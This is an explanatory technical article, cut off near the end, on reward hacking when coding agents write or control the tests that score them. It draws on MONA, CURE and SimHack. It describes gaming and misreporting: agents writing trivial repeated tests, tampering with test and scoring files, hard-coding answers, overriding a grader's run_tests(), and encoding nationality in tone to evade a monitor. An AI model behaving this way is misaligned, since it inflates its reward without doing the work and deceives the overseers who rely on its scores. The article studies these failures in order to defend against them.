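# Rewards computed from tests, checklists and reports that the agent wrote itself

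## What it means for an agent to write the tests it is scored on

Many AI systems that write computer programs learn from tests. The system writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and training makes the system more likely to write programs that pass. Usually people write the tests or take them from an existing software project, but in some schemes the system being trained also writes the tests used to score its program. Outside programming, an AI agent (a system that works through many steps, such as running commands and editing files) may write the checklist that a judge uses to grade its answer, or the progress report that someone relies on to decide whether the job is done.

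In *MONA* (2025), for example, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on small programming problems stated in English. For each problem, the model had to write ten test cases, each an input and its desired output. A language model judge graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model being trained then wrote a program and earned a further reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed.

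### The reward and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The *policy* is the model being trained, which turns situations into actions or text. The *reward* is a number that the designer's software computes for each attempt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, each *training step* begins with the policy making several attempts at the same problem. The software scores every attempt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make attempts with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. Suppose two programs out of eight pass all their tests and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update uses only these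 numbers, so it reinforces a program that passed because its tests were easy as much as one that passed because it was correct.

Let x stand for the task, y for the *work* (here a program) and t for the *yardstick*, the artifact against which a checker scores the work. The checker V runs y against t, and the reward is

R = V(y, t).

For a program and a set of tests, V can be the fraction of tests that the program passes. The designer cares instead about U(x, y), how well the work does what the task asked for, but nobody can observe U during training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) states that every checker engineers can build is a proxy for what people intended, and that people often cannot state their intention in full until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

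The task x affects the reward R only through t. If a person fixed t beforehand, the policy can raise R only by changing y. With a *self-authored yardstick*, the policy supplies both t and y, so R can rise while U stays the same. Getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want is usually called *reward hacking*. Researchers check for it by estimating U with *held-out tests*, which the agent neither wrote nor saw. Farquhar and colleagues did this and found that ordinary training on self-written tests could produce poor programs that earned a high reward.

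### One small task: the median

Suppose the task is "return the median of a list of numbers". Invent with Python, a collection of programming exercises, defines the median as the middle number of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. A *unit test* for this task can be a single line of code, such as `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) == 2.5`, which stops with an error if the function returns anything other than 2.5. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into a setup, an input and an *oracle*, the part that judges the result. Here the setup is empty, the input is the list and the oracle is the comparison with 2.5.

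The exercise site CheckiO gives four tests for the median. The table below shows the results of running them on three programs that differ from the definition above. The first returns the mean, the second takes the middle of the list without sorting it first, and the third sorts the list but returns the upper of the two middle numbers when the length is even.

| Input | Expected | Mean | Middle, unsorted | Sorted, upper middle |
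|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | 3 | 3 (pass) | 3 (pass) | 3 (pass) |
| [3, 1, 2, 5, 3] | 3 | 2.8 (fail) | 2 (fail) | 3 (pass) |
| [1, 300, 2, 200, 1] | 2 | 100.8 (fail) | 2 (pass) | 2 (pass) |
| [3, 6, 20, 99, 10, 15] | 12.5 | 25.5 (fail) | 59.5 (fail) | 15 (fail) |

If the first line were the whole yardstick, all three programs would earn full reward. The mean program would be a *false pass*, meaning bad work that the yardstick accepts. The test itself is correct, since the median of those five numbers is 3. A yardstick that has correct criteria but still accepts bad work is a *weak yardstick*.

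Even the full set of four misses some faults. In 2020 a user of the Euphoria programming language reported that its library function for the median returned 7 for the list (7, 9) and 9 for the list (9, 7). CraigWelch (2020) pointed out in *Error in median()* that the code returned the first number of any list shorter than three. CheckiO's shortest list has five numbers, so a function with only that fault would pass every test in the table.

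The upper-middle program is a harder case. It comes from a mailing-list exchange in which a reader objected that the median of 1 to 6 should be 3.5, not 4. In *Mean, median, and mode*, Carlson (2004) replied that a list of even length has three valid medians. If he is right and the task didn't specify which one to return, the last test produces a *false failure*, meaning that it rejects good work. Similarly, one of Invent with Python's tests requires `None` for an empty list, so it would reject a program that sensibly raised an error instead.

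Bad work can also pass because the yardstick has the same fault, which can happen in two ways. A *tailored yardstick* is fitted to the particular work so that it accepts the work's faults. For example, an agent might run the faulty Euphoria function on 7, 9, see the answer 7, and write `assert median([7, 9]) == 7`. A *shared error* is a misunderstanding that affects both the work and the test. For example, an agent might believe that "median" means "average", write a function that returns the mean, and write a test that requires 100.8 for the third list in the table. Hiding the program from the test's author would prevent the tailoring but not the shared error.

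### Yardsticks other than tests

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria that a judge, often another language model, checks one by one against a response. Designers use rubrics when running the agent's output is not enough to judge it. For web pages, the Qwen Team used rubrics that covered function, visual quality, layout and ease of use. An agent that writes its own rubric decides which qualities the judge checks.

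A *formal specification* states in mathematical language what a program must do, and a proof-checking program verifies that the code satisfies it. Reservoir's *Verified hand-written Lean solutions to HumanEval* collects small examples in the proof language Lean, in which a full solution has code, a statement of correctness and a proof. Even a flawless checker does not protect against a specification that requires too little. For the median, a specification might require that at least half the numbers be no larger than the result and at least half be no smaller. A weaker one might require only that the result lie between the smallest and largest numbers. Code that returns the mean satisfies the weaker specification, so the checker would correctly accept a proof of that, even though the mean is not generally the median.

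*Progress reports* and *targets* are looser measures. A report such as "function written, edge cases tested" serves as a measure when the reward depends on a person or model reading it. A target is a level fixed in advance, such as handling 1,000 numbers within a second. If the agent can choose ten seconds instead, it can make success easier without changing the function.

### Who writes, what the writer sees, what the writer earns

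Three design choices separate one scheme from another, and they matter more than the kind of yardstick.

The first is who writes it: a person, the policy itself, or a different model. A different model can be less independent than it seems. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained one model to write code and another to write tests, but both began as copies of the same model. Liang and colleagues warn that models with a common origin or common context can make correlated errors. They also point out that a description generated from faulty code still reflects the code's behaviour, even if the test writer reads only the description.

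It also matters whether the test writer sees the work first. Software engineers call testing *black-box* when the tester has only the task description and *white-box* when the tester can read the code. A black-box tester of the median function might never think of a two-number list, but a white-box tester who came across the Euphoria shortcut would try one at once. Reading the code also lets a tester tailor the tests to it. Wang and colleagues argue that a single model with white-box access drifts into *self-collusion*, in which its test-writing role writes easy tests for its code-writing role, and that designers of one-model schemes therefore have to hide the code and accept more generic tests.

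The remaining choice is whether the test writer earns anything from the resulting score. The DeepMind experiment varied only this choice, keeping the author, the order of work and the judge's grading the same. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforced the earlier step of writing them. Under the method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed, each step was reinforced only by its own immediate reward, so the agent gained nothing later from writing easy tests. This is a question of *credit assignment*, or how a training algorithm determines which earlier actions a reward should reinforce. Designers can also reverse the incentive, as in Code-A1, where the test writer earned more when the code failed, provided that the tests were valid.

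These choices can differ between training and use. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a system in which one policy writes both programs and tests. During training, reference tests supplied with the task determine the reward for a program, and a generated test earns reward for distinguishing programs that pass the reference tests from programs that fail them. In use, the model may write sixteen programs and sixteen tests, then use its own tests to select the program that passes the most.

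### Why designers accept the risk

Good tests are scarce, because writing them by hand takes a lot of work and even careful people make mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, or roughly 1,260 in all. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that for most of the problems these tests were too few to detect subtle bugs, and that an extended version, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many. According to the *EvalPlus Poster*, the team that built HumanEval+ also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. One was a missing bracket that made a date checker reject 31 December 1999.

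Taking tests from existing software yields more of them, but their quality is uneven. The Qwen Team automatically turned changes to public software projects into training tasks. Some of the resulting tests checked functions unrelated to the stated task, and others required a typo in the output. Another drawback for training is that fixed tests do not get harder as the policy improves.

For long and open-ended tasks, there may be no existing tests to use. A request to build a whole application leaves most details to the agent, so tests written beforehand cannot cover them. Expert reviewers could judge the results, but not as fast as training produces them.

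Still, an agent's own tests take little effort to produce, and writing one can be much easier than solving the task. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) works out the median of 1, 3, 2, 5 by sorting the list, noting that its length is even, and averaging the middle two, then records 2.5 as the expected value. This doesn't require a general median function. Short, tidy inputs save the most effort, but a wrong program often gives the right answer on them. For example, Invent with Python's tests for a median function include the list 1, 2, 3 and a shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 10, and a program that computed the mean instead would pass both.

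### Tampering with somebody else's tests

An agent can also raise its score by editing or deleting tests that other people wrote, which is a different problem from writing its own. In the Qwen Team's review of one model's attempts at software repair, the agent tampered with the tests in 3.69% of attempts and with the surrounding scoring software in 8.25%. Those attempts succeeded 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with the model's average of about 60%. The lower success rates do not show that tampering is harmless, because the researchers had already closed some of the easier loopholes and agents may resort to tampering when they are stuck.

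Designers can forbid tampering, which leaves evidence in the record of the agent's actions. They can make the test files read-only, restore the originals before scoring, or monitor the commands the agent runs. The Qwen Team used this kind of monitoring and a filter for badly specified tasks to cut the share of tasks solved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56% across three variants of a software-repair benchmark.

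Those defences depend on a distinction between files that the agent may change and files that it may not. The distinction is less clear when a developer asks an agent to change a program and update the tests to match. It disappears when the agent writes the tests it is scored on, because writing them is part of the assignment. An agent that submits only `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4, 5]) == 3` has broken no rule and written no false statement. The problem is the tests it left out, which a log of its actions does not list.

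## Why optimisation favours weak or tailored criteria

Suppose a model attempts many programming tasks. In each attempt it writes some tests and a program, and it earns a reward of 1 if the program passes those tests and 0 if it fails. The program is correct in 40% of attempts, whether the tests are strict or lax, and every correct program passes. No wrong program passes strict tests, so 40% of attempts with strict tests earn the reward. Five out of six wrong programs pass lax tests, which adds another 50% of attempts (five sixths of 60%), so 90% of attempts with lax tests earn the reward.

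Let q be the probability that the policy writes lax tests, and suppose that the kind of test has no effect on the program. The expected reward is

0.4(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.4 + 0.5q.

A policy that always writes strict tests has an expected reward of 0.4, and one that always writes lax tests has an expected reward of 0.9. Both write correct programs 40% of the time. Training on this reward raises q, and someone who watched only the reward would see it more than double even though the programs were correct no more often.

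### Selection without intention

Training can make lax tests more common even if the model has not learned that they raise the reward. Suppose q starts at 0.1. The average reward is then 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm described earlier, attempts with lax tests score about +0.9 on average and attempts with strict tests score about −0.1. The update reinforces all the text of a successful attempt, including its tests, so lax tests become more common. This raises the average reward against which later attempts are scored. By the time q reaches 0.5, attempts with strict tests score about −0.5 on average.

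*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) compares this kind of training to natural selection. In its mathematical model, outputs that get more reward than average become more common, and those that get less become rarer. The algorithm only reinforces outputs it samples, so an output that the agent never produces cannot spread. Rare outputs also spread slowly at first. In the example, the paper's formula makes the push towards lax tests about 26 times stronger at q = 0.5 than at q = 0.01. A training run could therefore look healthy for a while before its tests deteriorate.

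The example holds the share of correct programs fixed, but training can also improve the code. If c is the share of correct programs, the expected reward is c + (5/6)(1 − c)q. The reward rises at a rate of (5/6)(1 − c) as q increases and 1 − (5/6)q as c increases. At the starting point of c = 0.4 and q = 0.1, these rates are 0.5 and 0.92, so a small increase in c raises the reward more than an equal increase in q. Whether training mainly improves the code or loosens the tests depends on how easily the model can learn each one. A habit of writing easy tests works on every task, whereas writing correct programs requires solving each kind of problem.

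The formula also implies that the return on laxer tests is highest on hard tasks. It is 0.79 when only 5% of programs are correct and 0.08 when 90% are. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, describes a related finding that hacking succeeded most readily when honest success was scarce, in a setting where the model could overwrite its own evaluator.

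### A weaker signal for improving the code

Lax tests also make it harder for training to improve the programs. The algorithm learns from the difference in reward between correct and wrong programs, and lax tests shrink that difference. The table shows this for the example, assuming all attempts at a task use the same kind of test.

| | Strict tests | Lax tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 100% | 100% |
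| Wrong programs that pass | 0% | 83% |
| Average reward, correct minus wrong | 1 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Difference after dividing by the standard deviation | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Groups of eight attempts with identical scores | 2% | 43% |

The difference in the third row is the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass, which statisticians call Youden's index. Rad and colleagues show that it determines the direction of learning. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the usable signal falls to about a quarter of its original size instead of a sixth. The last row shows a separate loss of signal. When all eight attempts pass, each scores exactly the average, so the model learns nothing from the group.

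A weak signal might only slow progress. Rad and colleagues predict that as long as the index stays above zero, training with a faulty checker eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect one. At zero, learning should stop, and below zero the model should get worse. They trained a small model to write Python while flipping some of its rewards at random, and the change came at zero, as predicted. By this account, a fixed proportion of lax tests would slow training but do little other harm.

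However, the prediction depends on the checker's error rate staying independent of what the model learns. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models on sums of decimal numbers, with specific faults built into an otherwise perfect checker. Random faults mostly delayed learning. In another version, the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer, so almost every attempt earned the reward and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a sound checker. In a third version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the models learned to write Python-like code with an invented output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

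Not every weak test has this effect. Gupta and Joshi also describe training on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems whose supplied tests let some wrong programs through. The weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out tests barely changed, and the amount of undeserved reward did not grow over 800 steps. The tests stayed the same throughout training, and the model apparently found no general way to exploit their gaps. A model that writes its own tests can create such gaps itself.

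*The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. The MBPP result suggests more narrowly that an imperfect criterion becomes dangerous when the policy can reliably increase the number of false passes, and that writing the criterion itself gives the policy a very direct way to do so.

### Why checking the tests for correctness is not enough

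Having a judge check each test and reject any with a wrong expected value would not help in the example above, because the lax tests contain no errors. Both kinds of test are correct in the sense that every correct program passes them, but a test can be correct in this sense even if wrong programs also pass it.

To test a median function, an author could write three tests with the inputs [3], [1, 3, 5] and [9, 2, 3]. Each test correctly expects 3, so a judge would approve all three, but a program consisting only of `return 3` would pass them. Farquhar and colleagues describe how a model can make its programming task trivial, for example by writing tests that all have the same correct output.

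Rewarding test writers for correctness can make this worse. Wang and colleagues, who built the CURE system, warn that rewarding tests that all correct programs pass encourages trivial or overly permissive tests, since a test that rejects nothing always earns the reward. A more demanding test earns no more and is more likely to have a wrong expected value. Nunez and Najafirad (2026) call the resulting drift towards permissive tests "permissiveness collapse" in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*.

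They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write both programs and tests, and compared two rewards for the tests. The permissive reward was 1 if all the correct programs passed the test and 0 otherwise. The other reward increased with how well the test's results separated good programs from bad ones. On average across five benchmarks, the model solved 33.91% of problems with the permissive reward and 35.94% with the other. A model trained only to write programs solved 33.51%. Two independent runs of the full method differed by 0.61 points, so learning to write tests under the permissive reward may have added nothing. The experiment shows that permissive tests are poor training material, but it doesn't measure how far a model can inflate its own score, because tests supplied with the task determined the reward for the programs in every version.

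### Three ways to get the median wrong

Criteria that an agent writes for itself can fail in ways other than being weak. Suppose an agent writes a median function that sorts the list and, when the length is even, returns the lower of the two middle numbers. For [1, 3, 2, 5] it returns 2 instead of 2.5.

The agent might test only lists of odd length, for example with `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`. Such tests are *weak* because the faulty function passes them, even though every assertion is correct. Adding an input that exposes the fault fixes this, and one list of even length is usually enough. Models can leave such gaps even when they aren't rewarded for it. Nunez and Najafirad point out that tests sampled repeatedly from one model tend to cluster around the most typical inputs.

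The agent might instead run its function on [1, 3, 2, 5], see that it returns 2, and write `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) == 2`. This test is *tailored* to the function, which is bound to pass because its own output supplied the expected value. If the agent fills in every expected value this way, any deterministic function will pass its own tests, and the reward gives no information about whether the function is correct.

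Alternatively, the agent may sincerely believe that the lower middle number is the median. Without running the function first, it works out the answer by hand and again writes `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) == 2`. This is a *shared error*. The test file is identical to the tailored one, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by reading it. A log of the agent's commands might help, since it would show whether the agent ran the function on that list before writing the expected value.

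Tailoring can also occur without a reward. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) examined tests from 24 Java projects and found that the expected values written by language models mainly captured what the program did, not what its developers intended. The models still showed more potential to detect faults than EvoSuite, an older tool that records a program's current behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a follow-up in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. It adds that test-generation systems are typically evaluated on whether their tests pass and cover the changed code, and a test that copies a fault from the code does well on both measures.

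The remedy for tailoring is to hide the program and its output from whoever writes the expected values. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers took test inputs on which a faulty program and a correct one gave different results, then asked a language model to supply the expected values from the written task description alone.

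Correcting a shared error requires answers from a source without the same misunderstanding, such as a person, a trusted program or a worked example in the task. Hiding the program would not correct the error, and more tests by the same author would only repeat it.

Independent mistakes cause less trouble, because they seldom coincide. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model's most common answer to a mathematics problem served as the answer key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because a wrong answer rarely matched a wrong key. Wang and colleagues similarly note that in CURE, incorrect tests rarely favour incorrect programs. They list exceptions, including ambiguous tasks and tasks with only two possible outputs. A task that asks for the median of an even-length list is ambiguous, for example, because the lower middle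 value, the upper middle value and their average are all plausible answers.

Optimisation affects the three failures differently. Weak and tailored tests both raise the chance of a pass, so training favours them directly. A shared error earns the same reward as a correct program with a correct test, so training doesn't particularly favour it over getting both right. Training penalises disagreement between the program and the test. An attempt with the lower-middle function and a correct test for [1, 3, 2, 5] earns nothing, and the model can recover the reward by changing either the function or the test.

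A wrong expected value does more damage if the designer scores many programs against one set of tests. The test that requires 2 fails the correct function and passes the lower-middle one, so the difference in reward is −1 and training pushes the model towards the mistake. Gupta and Joshi report a comparable effect in a mathematics study that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

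### The incentive in causal terms

The calculation for strict and lax criteria needs numbers that designers rarely have in advance. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find this kind of incentive from the structure of a scheme alone. It represents the scheme as a *causal influence diagram*, a set of variables joined by arrows that run from cause to effect. One variable is the agent's decision and another is the quantity the agent maximises, which here is the reward R.

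When an agent writes its own tests, the decision D is what to write at the test-writing step. It determines the tests t, and the tests help determine the reward, so the diagram contains the path

D → t → R.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if controlling that variable is a means of getting reward. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected reward would change if only that variable were given the value that a different decision would have produced. In the example, where 40% of programs are correct whatever the tests, the optimal policy always writes lax tests and has an expected reward of 0.9. Replacing those tests with strict ones while keeping the same programs lowers the expected reward to 0.4, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over its tests.

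Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. "Allows" means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive, so a particular case can have the path without the incentive. For example, if every program were correct, strict and lax tests would both yield a reward of 1, and the agent would gain nothing by choosing one over the other.

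They give the example of redesigning a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to change the user's opinions. They propose rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original preferences. The system can then still raise its reward through its choice of posts, but not by changing the user's opinions. Similarly, when a programming agent is rewarded on fixed tests written by someone else, it can raise its reward only through the program.

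The method covers only a single decision, so an analyst has to treat the later program-writing step as fixed. It also cannot measure how strong an incentive is, so it does not distinguish a path that adds 0.5 to the reward from one that adds 0.0005. "Incentive" here refers to which policies earn the most reward and does not imply that the model has a motive.

### When the pull is small

Optimisation doesn't favour weak or tailored tests if no reward reaches the test-writing step. This is the case when a model only uses its tests to choose among finished programs and nobody trains it on the result. It can also be the case during training if each step earns only its own immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such short-sighted training removes the incentive to influence later rewards. Even without the incentive, the model's habits can make its tests weak, and it may still copy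 expected values from code it can see.

Designers can also reward strictness. If an attempt with strict tests earns a bonus b, the expected reward becomes 0.4 + 0.5q + b(1 − q), so lax tests lose their advantage only if b is greater than 0.5. More generally, when a fraction c of programs is correct, the bonus has to exceed (5/6)(1 − c), which rises to 0.79 when only 5% are correct. A bonus that works on easy tasks may therefore be too small on hard ones. In their work on Code-A1, Wang and colleagues likewise object to training one model in both roles because the reward for passing code can offset the penalty for weak tests. They avoid this by using separate models.

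Recognising strict tests is the harder problem. A test writer rewarded for every program that fails can earn the reward with impossible tests, so Code-A1 also requires tests to be valid. CURE and the method of Nunez and Najafirad reward a test for separating correct programs from wrong ones, but they need reference tests to identify the correct programs. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without reference tests to future work, and say it would have to deal with both permissiveness collapse and matching errors in the code and the tests.

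Occasional outside checks reduce the advantage of lax tests but don't remove it. If trusted tests score a randomly chosen share s of the attempts and the agent's own tests score the rest, the advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − s). Checking half the attempts therefore halves the advantage. The arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues show a similar pattern. According to Gupta and Joshi, using a perfect checker on every tenth training step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the outputs that the faulty checker rewarded.

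## What happens when a model is trained on tests it wrote

The calculation with strict and lax tests shows that a policy gets more reward by writing lax ones, but not that a real model will learn to write them. The clearest evidence on whether real models do comes from the Google DeepMind experiment on test-driven development, the practice of writing tests before the code. Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with an alternative in which the reward for the code does not reinforce the earlier step of writing the tests.

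### The task and its rewards

The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten unit tests for each problem. It then wrote a function to pass those tests, with the problem and the tests in its prompt.

Flash already did well on problems like these, so further training would not have improved it. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model in its prompts that it was "a bad programmer" whose task was to write an incorrect solution. Without this instruction, ordinary training still led to reward hacking, but the model had nothing new to learn from the alternative method. The researchers believe the instruction affects exploration and learning in subtle ways, so the results describe a deliberately weakened model.

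The problems came from MBPP, or Mostly Basic Python Problems. Many of its tests were wrong, and some of its problems were so ambiguous that expert programmers could not interpret them. The researchers used a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to rewrite the problems and to produce new tests and solutions. They then generated 20 solutions to each problem and grouped those that passed and failed the same tests. They kept a problem only if the largest group's share of the solutions exceeded the next group's by at least 50 percentage points. After adding new problems made in the same way, they had 649 for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty held-out tests. A model also helped write these held-out tests, so some may contain errors, but the model being trained had no control over them.

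The table lists the main parts of the reward.

| Step | What the software scored | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Average grade from a fixed copy of Flash: 1 for a valid and correct test, 0.3 for a test that is only one of these, 0 for neither | 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.1 |
| Tests | Number of tests | 1, minus 0.1 for each test above or below ten, multiplied by 0.1 |
| Code | Share of the model's own tests that the code passed | 0 to 1 |
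| Code | Length of the code | −0.002 per character |

Ten tests with perfect grades therefore added 0.1 to the total, while passing them added 1. Even ten valid tests with wrong expected values would have lowered the total by only 0.07. The length penalty was much larger, typically 0.2 to 1.0 for 100 to 500 characters. Easy tests could therefore raise the total in two ways, because they were easier to pass and a shorter program, with a smaller length penalty, could pass them.

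### How the tests deteriorated

Farquhar and colleagues ran each training method with ten random seeds. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the measured reward rose high, but the programs did badly on the held-out tests. The alternative method produced lower measured reward but better held-out scores. The paper includes sample transcripts that show how the agent's behaviour changed.

At the start of training, the tests were usually correct but somewhat narrow, and the programs had obvious mistakes. For example, when asked for the smaller of two numbers, the model wrote a function that returned the larger.

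After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better code, but their tests had begun to differ. For one problem, they had to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary agent tested it on nine single words, such as "python" and "bigdata", and on an empty string. The other agent's tests included sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. Both agents got some expected values wrong. The researchers suggest that the narrower tests may have been a sign of reward hacking before the training curves clearly showed it. This is one pair of transcripts, but it suggests that monitoring the variety of test inputs could give an earlier warning than monitoring the reward.

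After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking the reward. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] as both the input and the expected output. Its function returned the list unchanged, with `return A`, while the other agent wrote `sorted(A)`. Sorting a list in Python is easy, so the ordinary agent was not avoiding a hard problem. The researchers attribute the choice partly to the length penalty, although saving eight characters reduced the penalty by only 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and returning a constant.

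The agent wrote the ten sorting tests before any program existed, so it could not tailor them to a program's output. The tests were still weak, because the agent could choose ones that would make the next step easy.

### Rewarding each step only for itself

In the alternative method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), training reinforces an action only for its immediate reward. That reward includes an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later.

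In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in situation s₁ chooses the action a₁ that maximises

r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …].

Here r is the reward for a step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA removes everything inside the brackets and adds the overseer's approval. At each step the agent maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

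where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval.

For the coding task, let G(t) be the combined score for the quality and number of the tests t. As before, V(y, t) is the share of those tests that the program y passes. Let L(y) be the program's length in characters. Leaving out small penalties for malformed output and taking γ as 1, the two methods train the test-writing step to maximise different quantities:

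- ordinary training: 0.1 G(t) + E[V(y, t) − 0.002 L(y)]
- MONA: 0.1 G(t)

Both methods trained the code-writing step to maximise V(y, t) − 0.002 L(y). To implement MONA, the researchers let the model complete both steps as usual, then split the record into two one-step episodes before the update. They used the judge's score for the tests as the approval. Both methods used the same scores, so extra supervision did not cause the difference in held-out performance.

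Under MONA, ten demanding tests and ten trivial ones earn the same reward if the judge grades them equally. The better held-out scores therefore seem to have depended on the model's existing habits. A model that started with trivial tests might keep writing them unless the judge's approval also depended on the range of cases tested.

Farquhar and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an instrumental control incentive over the immediate state and that step's rewards, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has this incentive over all of them. The proof uses the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues. In the causal diagram for ordinary training, a path runs from the choice of tests, through the next prompt, to the reward for the code. Under MONA, the tests still affect how well the code scores, but the score no longer counts towards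 the objective for choosing tests.

Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, so it could still learn to write tests that impress the judge without being good. The paper also warns that a myopic agent can set up a hack by accident if the set-up earns a high immediate reward. For instance, if the judge makes fewer grading mistakes on simple tests, MONA would reinforce simple tests, and the code-writing step could exploit them.

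A small grid game gives some evidence that changed incentives matter as well as changed exploration. In the game, an agent should push one box into a hole watched by a camera, but it can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. One set of runs started with an agent that always blocked the camera. In the best of three runs, MONA trained the agent to stop doing this in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

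### What the method does not fix

MONA cannot prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the coding task, the model sees its tests before writing the program, so it could write a function that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. That function would earn full marks at the code-writing step however good the tests are. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect.

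Other researchers have observed this kind of hard-coding in training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems whose prompts contained example tests, and gave full reward to any program that passed them. Programs with hard-coded answers were rare at first but eventually dominated. One returned 3, 6 and 580986 for three inputs and 0 for everything else. People had supplied these tests, but a program can hard-code the answers to an agent's own tests in the same way.

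MONA can also limit performance. It produces an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would obtain, but a real overseer has less foresight and may fail to approve a good but surprising plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and experts initially took for a blunder. In January 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems in use at the time. Their argument depended on those systems being too weak to do much harm.

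The same paper's loan experiment shows that the source of the approval also matters. An agent first summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's income minus expenses did so only 70% of the time. Each right answer earned a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

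Ordinary training produced a higher score than that. The agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality made little difference to its performance.

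The researchers then based the approval on an actual outcome. They gave each summary to a *frozen* model, one that training no longer changes, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The hack returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model. In the coding task, this would mean approving tests according to how well a frozen model's code passed them. Easy tests would again earn more reward, even though the agent would gain nothing from its own later code.

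Independent work on MONA has so far concentrated on the grid game, for which DeepMind released code. DeepMind used proprietary methods to train its language models, so outsiders cannot repeat the coding experiment exactly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rechecked the released results for the game. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. Heath then trained classifiers to supply the approval. The best version produced no hacking, but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original, so the agent had probably not learned enough to hack or to behave as intended. The result therefore does not show whether learned approval would prevent hacking in a capable agent.

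### A loophole that let the model replace its tests

Unlike in the DeepMind experiment, the prompt in a study by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda did not ask the model to write tests. They took medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode and told the model in a short note that the grader would call a function named `run_tests()`. They did not show the model the function or mention that it could be changed. But if the model's answer contained its own `run_tests()`, the grader ran that version.

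Deng and colleagues describe a reward that gave code 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a test function the model wrote. A model that could not solve a problem could therefore get full reward by writing a function that checked almost nothing. Wong's team counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's function but failed the real tests.

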